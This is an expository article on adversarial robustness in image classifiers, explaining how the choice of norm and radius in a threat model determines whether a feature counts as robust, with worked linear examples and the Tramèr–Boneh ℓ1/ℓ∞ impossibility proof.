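# How the threat model decides which features count as robust

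## What makes a feature robust or non-robust

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberate change so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures to name what a picture shows, and the changes can be too faint for a person to notice. Some of this research divides the patterns a classifier relies on, called features, into robust and non-robust ones. A robust feature still indicates the right label after an adversary has made the most damaging change the rules allow. A non-robust feature indicates the right label on ordinary pictures, but an adversary following the same rules can remove it or make it indicate a wrong label. These rules, called the threat model, vary between studies. Some let the adversary change every pixel a little, some let the adversary change a few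 pixels completely, and others allow a small rotation of the whole picture.

The best-known illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They gave GoogLeNet, a neural network for image recognition, a photograph of a panda from the ImageNet dataset, and it answered "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, and moved every value by 0.007 in the direction that increased it. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person. On the network's input scale, 0.007 is about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

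Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain how small changes to an input can greatly change a model's output. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products. If the model has n weights of average size m, and the adversary moves each input number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε·m·n. No input number moves by more than ε, but the shift grows with n, which is in the thousands for an image.

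### Threat models and adversarial training

A threat model, or perturbation set, contains all the changes that the adversary may make to a given input. Researchers usually specify one by choosing a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a radius ε, which is the largest size allowed. The most common norms in the literature are ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the numbers in the input, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single number.

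Which of two changes is bigger can depend on which of the three norms is used. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Raising all of them by 0.01 is a change of size 0.01 in ℓ∞, about 0.55 in ℓ2 and about 31 in ℓ1. Raising a single number by 0.5 is a change of size 0.5 in all three. Of these two changes, an ℓ∞ adversary with radius 0.01 can make only the first, and an ℓ1 adversary with radius 0.5 can make only the second.

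The threat model also enters into the main defence, adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on inputs that an adversary has already perturbed. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form of it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25, and the network's error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its general form. Let θ stand for the network's parameters, L for its loss (a number that grows as its answers get worse), and S for the set of allowed perturbations. Training then looks for the θ that minimises

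E[ max{ L(θ, x + δ, y) : δ ∈ S } ],

where E is the average over inputs x with their labels y. The inner maximum is the adversary's problem: find the allowed perturbation δ that raises the loss most. In practice Mądry and colleagues approximated it by projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the result back into the allowed set whenever it strays outside. Their best CIFAR-10 network reached 46% robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that it still classified correctly under the strongest attack they tried.

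They noted that if the loss is small for every perturbation in S, no perturbation in S can fool the network, but this guarantees nothing about perturbations outside S. They wanted S to capture similarity as people perceive it. They used the ℓ∞ ball, which contains all changes up to a given ℓ∞ size, as one workable version and left more comprehensive versions to future research.

### The definitions

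Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, moved the idea of robustness from whole classifiers to single features. They consider a task with two classes, so that every label y is either +1 or −1, and they suppose that inputs and labels come from a fixed probability distribution. Their terms are these:

- A *feature* is any function f from an input to a real number. For convenience they shift and scale each feature so that it has mean zero and variance one. A function that computes how furry an image looks would be a feature.
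- A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ > 0, if E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ. The product y·f(x) is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign, so the condition requires them to agree on average.
- A ρ-useful feature is *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ > 0, if E[ inf{ y·f(x + δ) : δ ∈ Δ(x) } ] ≥ γ. Here Δ(x) is the set of perturbations that the adversary may apply to x.
- A *useful, non-robust feature* is ρ-useful for some ρ bounded away from zero, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

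The infimum, written inf, is the lowest value that y·f(x + δ) reaches or approaches as δ runs through Δ(x). The adversary therefore picks a separate perturbation for each input, always the one that does that input's agreement with the label the most harm, and the average comes afterwards. Because it is an average, a robust feature can fail on many individual inputs. Take a feature that equals the label on every unmodified input, and suppose that the adversary can reverse it on 30% of inputs and cannot touch it on the rest. Its worst-case correlation is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and it counts as robust. If the adversary can reverse it on 60% of inputs, the figure is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and it counts as non-robust. (Read strictly, the definitions leave a feature whose worst-case correlation is exactly zero in neither class. It does no harm to count it as non-robust, since the adversary has removed all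 that made it useful.)

In this framework, a classifier takes a weighted sum of features and outputs its sign. Standard training rewards reliance on every useful feature, regardless of what an adversary could do to it. Adversarial training computes the loss under the worst perturbation in Δ(x), so it penalises reliance on useful features that Δ can reverse.

The definition has a gap unrelated to the choice of Δ. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) blends a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The robust part makes the blend useful and the fragile part lets an adversary reverse it, so the blend meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature even though neither part is both predictive and fragile. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their formal definitions permit such cases, but argue that their experiments exclude them.

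### A term with two places

Ilyas and colleagues define robustness relative to "some specified set of valid perturbations" Δ, but they don't specify what Δ should contain. The same feature can therefore be robust under one choice of Δ and non-robust under another. If Δ(x) contains only the zero perturbation, every useful feature is robust. If Δ(x) lets the adversary replace x with any input, no feature is robust, because a function with mean zero and variance one takes both positive and negative values, and the adversary can always find an input where its sign is the opposite of the label's.

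Adding perturbations to Δ can only lower the infimum, so a feature that is robust under one set is robust under every subset of it. As a ball in one norm grows, a feature can therefore change only once, from robust to non-robust. Balls in different norms need not be nested. The CIFAR-10 arithmetic above showed that the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.01 and the ℓ1 ball of radius 0.5 each contain perturbations that the other lacks, so robustness under one does not by itself determine whether a feature is robust under the other.

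"Robust" is thus a relative term, like "taller", and the full expression is "robust under Δ". The Δ is easy to overlook. Goh writes the perturbation set as ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, which assumes that some norm defines it. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, include the ℓ2 norm in their definition of a robust feature, so "robust" in their paper means "robust under an ℓ2 ball". Such a convention is fine within one paper, but it can mislead readers who repeat the conclusion without stating the convention.

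Ilyas and colleagues showed how robustness depends on the threat model by studying two Gaussian classes with opposite means and the same covariance. The best classifier for such data measures distance relative to the data's spread in each direction, while their adversary measures it in ℓ2. A step of ℓ2 length 0.5 covers five standard deviations in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.1, but only a tenth of one where it is 5, so the adversary can do a great deal in the first direction and almost nothing in the second. They proved that, for a fixed total variance, the extra loss the adversary can cause is smallest when the variance is equal in all directions, which is when the two measures of distance agree up to scale. (The proof penalizes the adversary for ℓ2 length and sets no hard limit.) They also showed, for a slightly relaxed version of the problem, that adversarial training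 with a growing radius blends the data's measure of distance with ℓ2. On this account, a non-robust feature reflects a mismatch between the measure of distance that comes from the data and the one the researcher chose.

### The two dataset experiments

The definitions became well known because of two experiments that Ilyas and colleagues ran alongside them. On CIFAR-10, both experiments used the ℓ2 norm with a radius of 0.5.

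One experiment tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. The researchers first trained a network adversarially. For each training image x, they took another training image at random and altered it step by step until the values in the network's last layer before its output nearly matched those that x produces. They gave the altered image the label of x. Since the starting image had no connection with that label, only the features that the adversarially trained network used should still have predicted it. They then trained a new network on this "robustified" set in the standard way, with no adversary. As a control, they built a second set the same way, using a standard network in place of the adversarially trained one. All the accuracies below are on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

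| Training | Unmodified images | ℓ2 attack, radius 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, on robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, on the control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robustified set produced an accurate and moderately robust network, which standard training on ordinary data normally does not, so some of the fragility of ordinary networks comes from the data. The network was still much less robust than adversarially trained ones. The set also depends on the threat model of the network used to build it, because the filter kept the features that survived ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.5.

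For the other experiment they built a training set whose only useful features should be non-robust. They perturbed each image, within the ℓ2 radius of 0.5, until a standard network assigned it to a target class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person the images look mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats, for example. A new network trained on this set still reached 63.3% accuracy on the original test images when they chose the target classes at random, and 43.7% when they always chose the next class in the list, so that every dog was labelled a frog. Random guessing would give 10%. The tiny perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help to classify ordinary images.

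The 43.7% from the fixed relabelling is better evidence than the higher figure from the random one. Replying to critics in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that robust features can leak into the randomly relabelled set. An attack too weak to reverse a robust feature can still push it slightly towards the target label, and when labels are random, that is enough to create a correlation. Under the fixed relabelling, the robust features still strongly indicate the old class, which is now the wrong answer, and a small push cannot offset that. Springer and colleagues repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got 46.8% with random relabelling and 21.9% with fixed relabelling. The effect appeared again, but the fixed-relabelling figure was about half the earlier 43.7%, so the size of the effect seems to depend on details of the training.

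The two experiments establish that some useful features are non-robust under one particular Δ. They do not show that all adversarial examples exploit such features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed some that are aberrations of the classifier and correspond to nothing in the data, and Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise.

### From "not robust" to "incomprehensible"

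The abstract of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas and colleagues, describes non-robust features as highly predictive, "yet brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". The four definitions don't mention people, so the "thus" depends on a premise they don't contain. The group supplied it in a post of the same title on its blog, Gradient Science. They wrote that they consider only "perturbation sets that do not affect human classification performance", and so they expect people to rely on robust features alone.

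By assumption, no perturbation in Δ changes how people classify an image. If a feature is non-robust under Δ, some perturbations in Δ make it evidence against the true label. If people relied on that feature, those perturbations would change their answers, so people do not rely on it.

The premise concerns one choice of Δ, for which it is quite plausible. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 to a CIFAR-10 image is hard to see, and the sample images in the paper look nearly identical to the originals. The premise would fail for a radius large enough to make a cat look like a dog, because a feature that is non-robust under such a Δ could be the one people use. So the inference to human perception is only as good as the match between Δ and human perception, and the definition of a robust feature does not require that match. The paper partly acknowledges this when it calls the notion of robustness "human-specified"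 and the notion of similarity behind it "human-selected".

The fact that a feature is non-robust does not show that people cannot understand it, even when Δ contains only changes that no person would notice. People may use the feature as one cue among many. Someone who recognises a cat by its ears, eyes, fur and whiskers understands what whiskers are, but will still call it a cat when the whiskers have gone. Springer and colleagues found some evidence for this reading. They trained networks on datasets relabelled by a fixed rule, from which a network should learn only non-robust features, and tested them on robustified images, where only robust features should help. If the two kinds of feature responded to unrelated patterns, the networks should have done no better than chance. On a nine-class subset of ImageNet, where chance is about 11%, they scored between 22% and 24% on images robustified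 with adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, they scored only 11% to 14%. Springer and colleagues conclude that many non-robust features respond to small parts of patterns that people do recognise, such as a dog's nose.

The argument also implies only that what people rely on must be robust under Δ, not that whatever is robust under Δ means something to people. A feature could survive every ℓ2 change of size 0.5 and still be one that nobody would think to look for. Engstrom and colleagues agreed with two critics, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer, that norm-bounded perturbations are "a very small subset" of those that a model ought to withstand. They added that further families of useful but incomprehensible features would only strengthen their thesis that models rely on patterns foreign to people. This is a fair defence of the thesis, but it also means that robustness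 within an ℓ2 ball does not separate the features people understand from those they don't.

Two questions remain. The first is how often changing Δ changes whether a feature counts as robust, for example when Δ goes from one norm to another, from a small radius to a larger one, or from faint noise to a rotation. If this almost never happened, there would be no need to name a Δ when calling a feature robust. The second is whether one Δ should take precedence over the others. The argument that non-robust features are incomprehensible to humans needs such a Δ, namely the set of changes that don't affect human judgement. It assumes that this set exists and that researchers can find it.

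## How the norm and the radius change the verdict on a single feature

For linear features, a formula gives the exact effect of the norm and the radius on robustness. A linear feature is a weighted sum of the input numbers, f(x) = w·x, where w is the list of weights. Most features inside a neural network are not linear, but Goh restricted his comment on the work of Ilyas and colleagues to linear ones.

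### The dual-norm formula

Suppose that an adversary adds a perturbation δ to the input x. The feature's value becomes w·x + w·δ. The adversary wants to push this value away from the label y, which means making y·(w·δ) as negative as possible with a δ no larger than the radius ε. Hölder's inequality limits how far this can go. For any two lists of numbers w and δ,

|w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖ₚ · ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

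The factor ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the perturbation in the adversary's norm, which is at most ε. The factor ‖w‖_q is the size of the weights in a partner norm, the dual norm. For every w, some δ makes the two sides equal. An adversary with radius ε can therefore lower y·f(x) by exactly ε times the dual norm of w, and by no more. The most harmful δ looks different in each norm:

- Under ℓ∞, the adversary moves every number by the full ε, each in the harmful direction. The dual norm is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues' ε·m·n is this same product.
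- Under ℓ2, the adversary moves the input along the direction of w. The dual norm is ℓ2 again.
- Under ℓ1, the adversary spends the whole budget on the number with the largest weight. The dual norm is ℓ∞, the size of that largest weight.

The damage is the same for every input, so it is also the average damage:

worst-case correlation = E[ y·f(x) ] − ε · (dual norm of w).

As the radius grows, the worst-case correlation falls linearly from its value on unmodified data. It reaches zero at the critical radius, which is E[ y·f(x) ] divided by the dual norm of w. The feature is robust only at smaller radii. Each norm has its own dual, so a feature has a separate critical radius for each norm.

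Goh's formula divides w by the feature's standard deviation so that the feature has variance one. This doesn't affect the critical radius, because it divides both the clean correlation and the dual norm by the same positive number and leaves their ratio unchanged.

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, found the same dual norms in the geometry of linear classifiers. The distance from an input to the classifier's decision boundary is |w·x + b| divided by the dual norm of w, where b is the classifier's constant term. For one linear classifier, switching norms therefore rescales every distance by the same constant. Switching from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 multiplies distances by 1 if all the weight is on a single input number, and by the number of inputs if the weight is spread evenly.

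### Two features under three norms

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) compares two classifiers at these extremes to show that a feature's robustness depends on the type of perturbation. In a numerical version of its example, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of 10,001 numbers. One number equals the label, though in the paper's version it may sometimes be wrong. The other 10,000 are mostly noise. Given the label, they are independent, and each has a mean of 0.02 times the label and a variance of 1.

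Feature A is the single number that equals the label, so its clean correlation is 1. Its list of weights contains a single 1 and is otherwise zero, so the list has size 1 under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The feature's critical radius is therefore also 1 under all three.

Feature B is the sum of the 10,000 noisy numbers, scaled to variance one. Before scaling, the sum averages 200 times the label, and its noise has a standard deviation of 100. If the noise is Gaussian, the sign of the sum matches the label about 97.7% of the time, so B is very useful too. The unscaled weights are 10,000 ones, with a norm of 10,000 in ℓ1, 100 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞. Dividing 200 by the dual norm gives a critical radius of 200 under ℓ1, 2 under ℓ2 and 0.02 under ℓ∞.

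Scaling a feature doesn't change these radii. The standard deviation of the sum, counting both the label's effect and the noise, is √(200² + 100²), or about 223.6. Dividing by it gives B a clean correlation of 0.894 and weights with an ℓ2 norm of 0.447. The ℓ2 critical radius is 0.894 / 0.447, which is still 2.

| Threat model | Worst-case correlation of A | Worst-case correlation of B | Robust |
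|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, radius 0.1 | 0.90 | −3.58 | A only |
| ℓ1, radius 10 | −9.00 | 0.85 | B only |
| ℓ2, radius 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | A and B |
| ℓ2, radius 1.5 | −0.50 | 0.22 | B only |

(Values below −1 are possible because the adversary can push a feature beyond any value it takes on ordinary inputs.)

An ℓ∞ adversary with radius 0.1 cannot turn a +1 into a negative number, so A survives. A shift of 0.02 cancels the faint signal in each noisy number, and this adversary can shift all 10,000 of them by 0.1, so B fails. An ℓ1 adversary with a budget of 10 can easily reverse the one number that A reads, but it can move the unscaled sum behind B by only 10 out of 200.

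The verdict on A changes between the two ℓ2 rows, even though the norm is the same. B passes at both radii, but barely at a radius of 1.5, where its sign still matches the label for about 69% of inputs.

B's ℓ1 critical radius is so large because B pools many signals. Each noisy number, used alone as a feature, has a critical radius of 0.02 in all three norms. Adding 10,000 of them multiplies the ℓ1 critical radius by 10,000 and the ℓ2 critical radius by 100, but leaves the ℓ∞ critical radius at 0.02. Pooling therefore helps against an adversary who can make large changes to only a few numbers, but not against one who can change all of them slightly. Tramèr and Boneh also proved that, on data like this, no classifier's accuracy beats guessing when averaged over an ℓ1 and an ℓ∞ adversary of suitable radii.

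The critical radius of a linear feature also cannot exceed the size of μ in the adversary's norm, where μ is the average input with label +1 and −μ is the average input with label −1. An adversary with that radius can subtract μ from every input labelled +1 and add it to every input labelled −1. Both averages then become zero, and so does the correlation of every linear feature with the label. In the example, this limit is 201 under ℓ1, about 2.24 under ℓ2 and 1 under ℓ∞. A reaches the ℓ∞ limit, and B comes close to the other two.

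In the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, the gap between a classifier's critical radius and this ceiling measures the mismatch between data and norm. The most accurate classifier in that model is linear, and if the directions vary independently, its weight in each direction is the mean divided by the variance. Suppose one direction has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1, and another has mean 5 and standard deviation 5. The weights are then 20 and 0.2, and the ℓ2 critical radius is 0.25, against a ceiling of about 5. With equal variances, the weights would be proportional to the means and the critical radius would reach the ceiling. Adversarial training, in the relaxed version of the model, keeps the learned means the same and increases the learned variances, with a much larger proportional increase for small variances than for large ones. If the added term in their formula is 1, the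 variances of 0.01 and 25 become about 1.1 and 27, and the critical radius rises from 0.25 to about 3.7.

### When one threat model contains another

Some verdicts carry over from one norm to another. A feature that is robust under one set of perturbations is also robust under any subset, so a favourable verdict for one ball also holds for any ball inside it.

A common ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10 images is 8/255. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this adversary can change every value by up to eight steps. Changing all 3,072 values by the full amount gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length √3072 · 8/255, or about 1.74. No perturbation in the ℓ∞ ball is longer, so the whole ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74. A feature that is robust at ℓ2 radius 1.74 is therefore also robust at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. The converse does not follow, because an ℓ2 adversary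 with radius 1.74 can also change three colour values all the way from 0 to 1.

A feature that is robust at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which Ilyas and colleagues used for their CIFAR-10 experiments, may or may not survive an ℓ∞ attack of radius 8/255. The largest ℓ∞ ball inside that ℓ2 ball has a radius of only 0.5/√3072, or about 0.009, which is 2.3/255.

Göpfert and colleagues note that, at equal radii, the ℓ∞ ball contains the ℓ2 ball, which contains the ℓ1 ball, and conclude that robustness under ℓ∞ implies robustness under the other norms. This is correct but of little help at the radii researchers use. A feature that is robust at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 is guaranteed to be robust at ℓ2 radius 8/255, which is about a sixteenth of the ℓ2 radius of 0.5 that researchers use.

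Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, worked out when neither of two balls contains the other. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image, this is true of any ℓ2 ball with a radius between 0.03 and 1.74, and any ℓ1 ball with a radius between 0.03 and about 96. The ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is well within the ℓ2 range. They also attacked normally trained networks with ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations, at the radii used in their experiments. No adversarial example from either attack lay inside the other attack's ball.

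The dual-norm formula leaves out the requirement that colour values stay between 0 and 1. An adversary who wants to produce a valid image can therefore use only a subset of the perturbations in the ball. By the subset rule, a feature that the formula classes as robust is still robust under this restriction, but one that it classes as non-robust may turn out to be robust.

An adversary may also be able to choose between two threat models. A linear feature that is robust under each one is also robust under their union, because under a given threat model it loses the same amount on every input. Other features may be robust under each threat model but not under the union. For example, if a feature equals the label on every unmodified input, and an ℓ1 adversary can reverse it on 30% of inputs and an ℓ∞ adversary on a different 30%, it is robust under each threat model. But an adversary who can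 use either kind of perturbation can reverse it on 60% of inputs, so it is non-robust under the union.

For linear features, robustness under two norms can imply robustness under a third. Croce and Hein showed that a linear classifier that withstands an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ∞ ball also withstands their convex hull, which contains every weighted average of perturbations from the two balls. For a CIFAR-10 image with an ℓ1 radius of 10 and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, their formulas give a radius of about 0.18 for the largest ℓ2 ball inside the union of the two balls and about 0.56 for the largest inside the convex hull. A linear feature that is robust under both balls is therefore also robust at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, while for other features, robustness under both balls guarantees ℓ2 robustness only up to about 0.18.

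Hölder's inequality leads to the same conclusion. It implies that the ℓ2 critical radius of a linear feature is at least √(r₁·r∞), where r₁ and r∞ are its critical radii under ℓ1 and ℓ∞. For feature B, this lower bound is √(200 · 0.02) = 2.

### Features that are not linear

For other features, the dual-norm formula is an approximation. Near a given input, a smooth function behaves like a linear one whose weights are its gradient, the list of rates at which its output changes with each input number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, uses this fact to show that an adversary can raise a network's loss by, to first order, ε times the dual norm of the loss's gradient. The same reasoning applied to a feature gives a critical radius of roughly the clean correlation divided by the average dual norm of the feature's gradient. The estimate becomes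 less accurate as the radius grows, because the gradient changes as the input moves.

The gradient also differs between inputs, so no single constant converts radii in one norm into radii in another. Göpfert and colleagues illustrated this with two-number inputs and a classifier whose decision boundary is a parabola. All their inputs were at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from the curve, but their ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances varied. As the ℓ2 radius grows, the share of inputs on which an adversary succeeds jumps from none to all at a radius of 1. Under ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the share rises in steps. A feature with a curved boundary can therefore look equally robust on a set of inputs in one norm and unevenly robust in another.

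The robustness of such features is also harder to measure. The formula gives an exact verdict for a linear feature, but for a feature inside a network, researchers usually have to search for harmful perturbations. If they find none, the search may have missed them, so a feature that appears robust under a given norm and radius may only be robust against the attack used to test it.

### Why a verdict needs a radius

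Every useful linear feature has a positive critical radius in every norm, because its clean correlation is positive and its weights are finite. It is therefore robust at a small enough radius and non-robust at a large enough one. Calling a linear feature "robust under ℓ2" without giving a radius means only that the feature is useful.

Some definitions of a robust feature explicitly include the distance and the radius. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) calls a function (ε, δ, γ)-robust with respect to a chosen distance if, for a randomly drawn input x, the chance that some input within distance ε of x changes the function's value by δ or more is at most γ. The definition doesn't involve the label, and the function only has to vary across the data. The paper gives an example with two clusters, where points in the same cluster are at most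 4ε apart and points in different clusters are at least 10ε apart. A feature that has one value on the first cluster and a different value on the second is perfectly robust at radius ε, because no perturbation of that size can bring a point near the other cluster. If the nearest points in the two clusters are exactly 10ε apart, an adversary with a radius of 5ε can move them to the same place, where every feature has the same value for both.

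Göpfert and colleagues call the norm and the radius "two somewhat arbitrary choices", and suggest replacing the single figure for a classifier's robustness with a curve that shows its error at every radius. For a linear feature, the equivalent curve is the straight line given by the dual-norm formula, and the feature's clean correlation and critical radius fully determine that line. Reporting these two numbers and the norm would be more informative than calling the feature "robust". They don't show whether a radius is sensible, though, since it may be large enough to change what the input depicts.

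*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) used a specific radius to test whether robust features had leaked into the relabelled training sets of Ilyas and colleagues. The test needed features that were certain to be robust, so Goh took the ten linear features of an adversarially trained linear model on CIFAR-10, one for each class, and certified them for an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. A linear classifier using these features alone reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images after training on the randomly relabelled set, and 6.81% after training on the set with fixed relabelling. Chance is 10%, so he found leakage only in the randomly relabelled set.

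The perturbations in those sets could have an ℓ2 length of up to 0.5, twice Goh's radius. A feature with a critical radius of 0.3 would count as robust for Goh, although the attack that built the data could have reversed it. The 6.81% accuracy suggests that such reversals were not the main effect. If the attack had reversed most of the ten features, they would have pointed to the new labels, and accuracy on ordinary images should have risen above chance.

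In their reply to Goh, Ilyas and colleagues described a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and wrote that with ε = 0.1 it is "certainly a robust feature", but they didn't name a norm. If the feature is a single input number, like feature A, its critical radius is 1 under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so the claim holds under all three. If it were a sum of many weak signals, like feature B, the claim would be false under ℓ∞.

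In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues tested how much the radius matters, using five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images that includes CT slices, X-rays, ultrasound scans and tissue samples. In their main tests, "non-robust" meant non-robust at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. They used Ilyas and colleagues' random-relabelling method, keeping each perturbation within that radius. New networks trained on the relabelled images did well above chance on the original test images. Their balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes, so that common ones don't dominate) was 59.24% on the tissue dataset PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on the chest X-ray dataset PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%.

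They also trained networks adversarially at 4/255 to make them rely mainly on robust features. On PathMNIST, an ordinary network reached 88.55% accuracy and an adversarially trained one 76.08%. Under attack at the same radius, the ordinary networks' accuracy fell to almost zero on all five datasets, while the adversarially trained ones kept between 57% and 74%.

Mouton and colleagues then repeated the comparison on ordinary test images with a radius of 8/255. The adversarially trained networks became slightly less accurate on every dataset. The networks trained only on non-robust features gained a little accuracy on some datasets and lost more on others, but stayed well above chance. The finding that medical images contain useful non-robust features therefore holds at both radii, though random relabelling can let some robust features leak in.

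Any feature with an ℓ∞ critical radius between 4/255 and 8/255, or about 0.016 and 0.031, is robust in the main tests and non-robust in the repeated ones, so the repetition doesn't show that the same features are non-robust at both radii. Feature B, with a critical radius of 0.02, would change from robust to non-robust. The lower accuracy of the networks trained at 8/255 fits this, since adversarial training at a larger radius leaves them fewer features to rely on. Mouton and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a larger radius more strongly constrains the features a network can use.

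They also differ from Ilyas and colleagues in classing a feature as robust if it survives the perturbation that most raises the whole network's loss. A feature that survives this perturbation may still fail against one aimed at it alone. Both of their radii are ℓ∞ radii and differ only by a factor of two, whereas feature B's critical radius changes by a factor of 10,000 between the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms.

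## A proof that ℓ∞ and ℓ1 robustness can exclude each other

Feature A, the single strong number, withstands small ℓ∞ changes but not ℓ1 changes, while feature B, the pooled sum of 10,000 weak numbers, withstands small ℓ1 changes but not ℓ∞ changes. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for data of this kind and at certain radii, no classifier can withstand both adversaries, whether by using a third feature or by combining A and B.

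### The data

They took their data distribution from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The strong coordinate x₀, which feature A uses, equals the label y with probability p₀ ≥ 0.5 and −y otherwise. The weak coordinates x₁ to x_d, which feature B sums, are Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some positive constant α. Given the label, all the coordinates are independent. The example with features A and B is the case p₀ = 1, d = 10,000 and α = 2, so η = 0.02.

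Tsipras and colleagues had built the distribution to show that accuracy can conflict with robustness. They proved that a classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δ·p₀/(1 − p₀) against an ℓ∞ adversary with radius 2η or more. If the strong coordinate matches the label 95% of the time, a classifier with 99% accuracy on unmodified inputs has at most 19% accuracy under attack. Accuracy above 95% has to come from the weak coordinates, and this adversary can make those match the wrong label.

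Tsipras and colleagues called the strong coordinate robust and the weak ones non-robust. These names fit an ℓ∞ adversary, but they would need to be swapped for an ℓ1 adversary with radius 2. The paper doesn't discuss that case, though it calls the choice of the right perturbation set "a domain specific question".

### Average risk and union risk

Tramèr and Boneh state their result in terms of error rates, which they call risks. The adversarial risk of a classifier under one threat model is the share of inputs for which some allowed perturbation makes its answer wrong. For two threat models S₁ and S₂, they define two combined risks:

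- The *average risk* is the mean of the adversarial risks under S₁ and S₂.
- The *union risk* is the adversarial risk when the adversary may choose, for each input, any perturbation from S₁ or S₂. It equals one minus the union accuracy.

The union risk is never lower than the average risk, because an adversary who can choose between the two attacks does at least as well as with either one alone. The gap depends on whether the same inputs fail under both threat models. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) describes the two extremes. If the inputs that fail under one threat model include all those that fail under the other, the union risk equals the larger of the two single risks. If every input fails under exactly one of them, the union risk is 1. Tramèr and Boneh consider the union risk more relevant to security, but use the average risk in their theorem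 because it shows the trade-off more clearly. Any lower bound on the average risk also holds for the union risk.

They call two threat models mutually exclusive perturbations if every classifier has an average risk of at least 1/|C|, where |C| is the number of classes. With two classes, the threshold is 1/2, the error rate of guessing. With ten classes, it is 1/10, while guessing has an error rate of 9/10. Read literally, the definition could then apply even if some classifier were right 85% of the time on average over the two adversaries. A threshold of 1 − 1/|C| would fit their informal description, that no model has "non-trivial" average risk. The difference doesn't affect the theorem, which concerns two classes.

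### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of the paper pairs an ℓ∞ adversary of radius 2η with an ℓ1 adversary of radius 2. On the distribution above, every classifier has an average risk of at least 1/2 against these two adversaries. A classifier that always outputs +1 achieves exactly 1/2, so no classifier does better than one that ignores its input.

The proof needs only one simple attack for each adversary.

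1. The ℓ1 adversary replaces x₀ with −x₀. This changes one number by 2, which is the whole budget. The strong coordinate now has the distribution that belongs to the opposite label, and the weak coordinates are as they were.
2. The ℓ∞ adversary subtracts 2ηy from every weak coordinate. Their mean moves from ηy to −ηy and their variance stays at 1, so the weak coordinates now have the distribution that belongs to the opposite label. The strong coordinate is as it was.
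3. Take an input with label +1 after the ℓ∞ attack. Its strong coordinate points to +1 and its weak coordinates point to −1. Now take an input with label −1 after the ℓ1 attack. Its strong coordinate, once reversed, points to +1, and its weak coordinates still point to −1. The two inputs come from the same distribution, so nothing in them can show which label is correct. The same is true with the signs swapped.
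4. Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 when the strong coordinate points to +1 and the weak ones to −1, and let b be the probability that it answers +1 in the reverse case. Its accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack is (a + 1 − b)/2. Its accuracy under the ℓ1 attack is (b + 1 − a)/2. These add up to 1, whatever a and b are.
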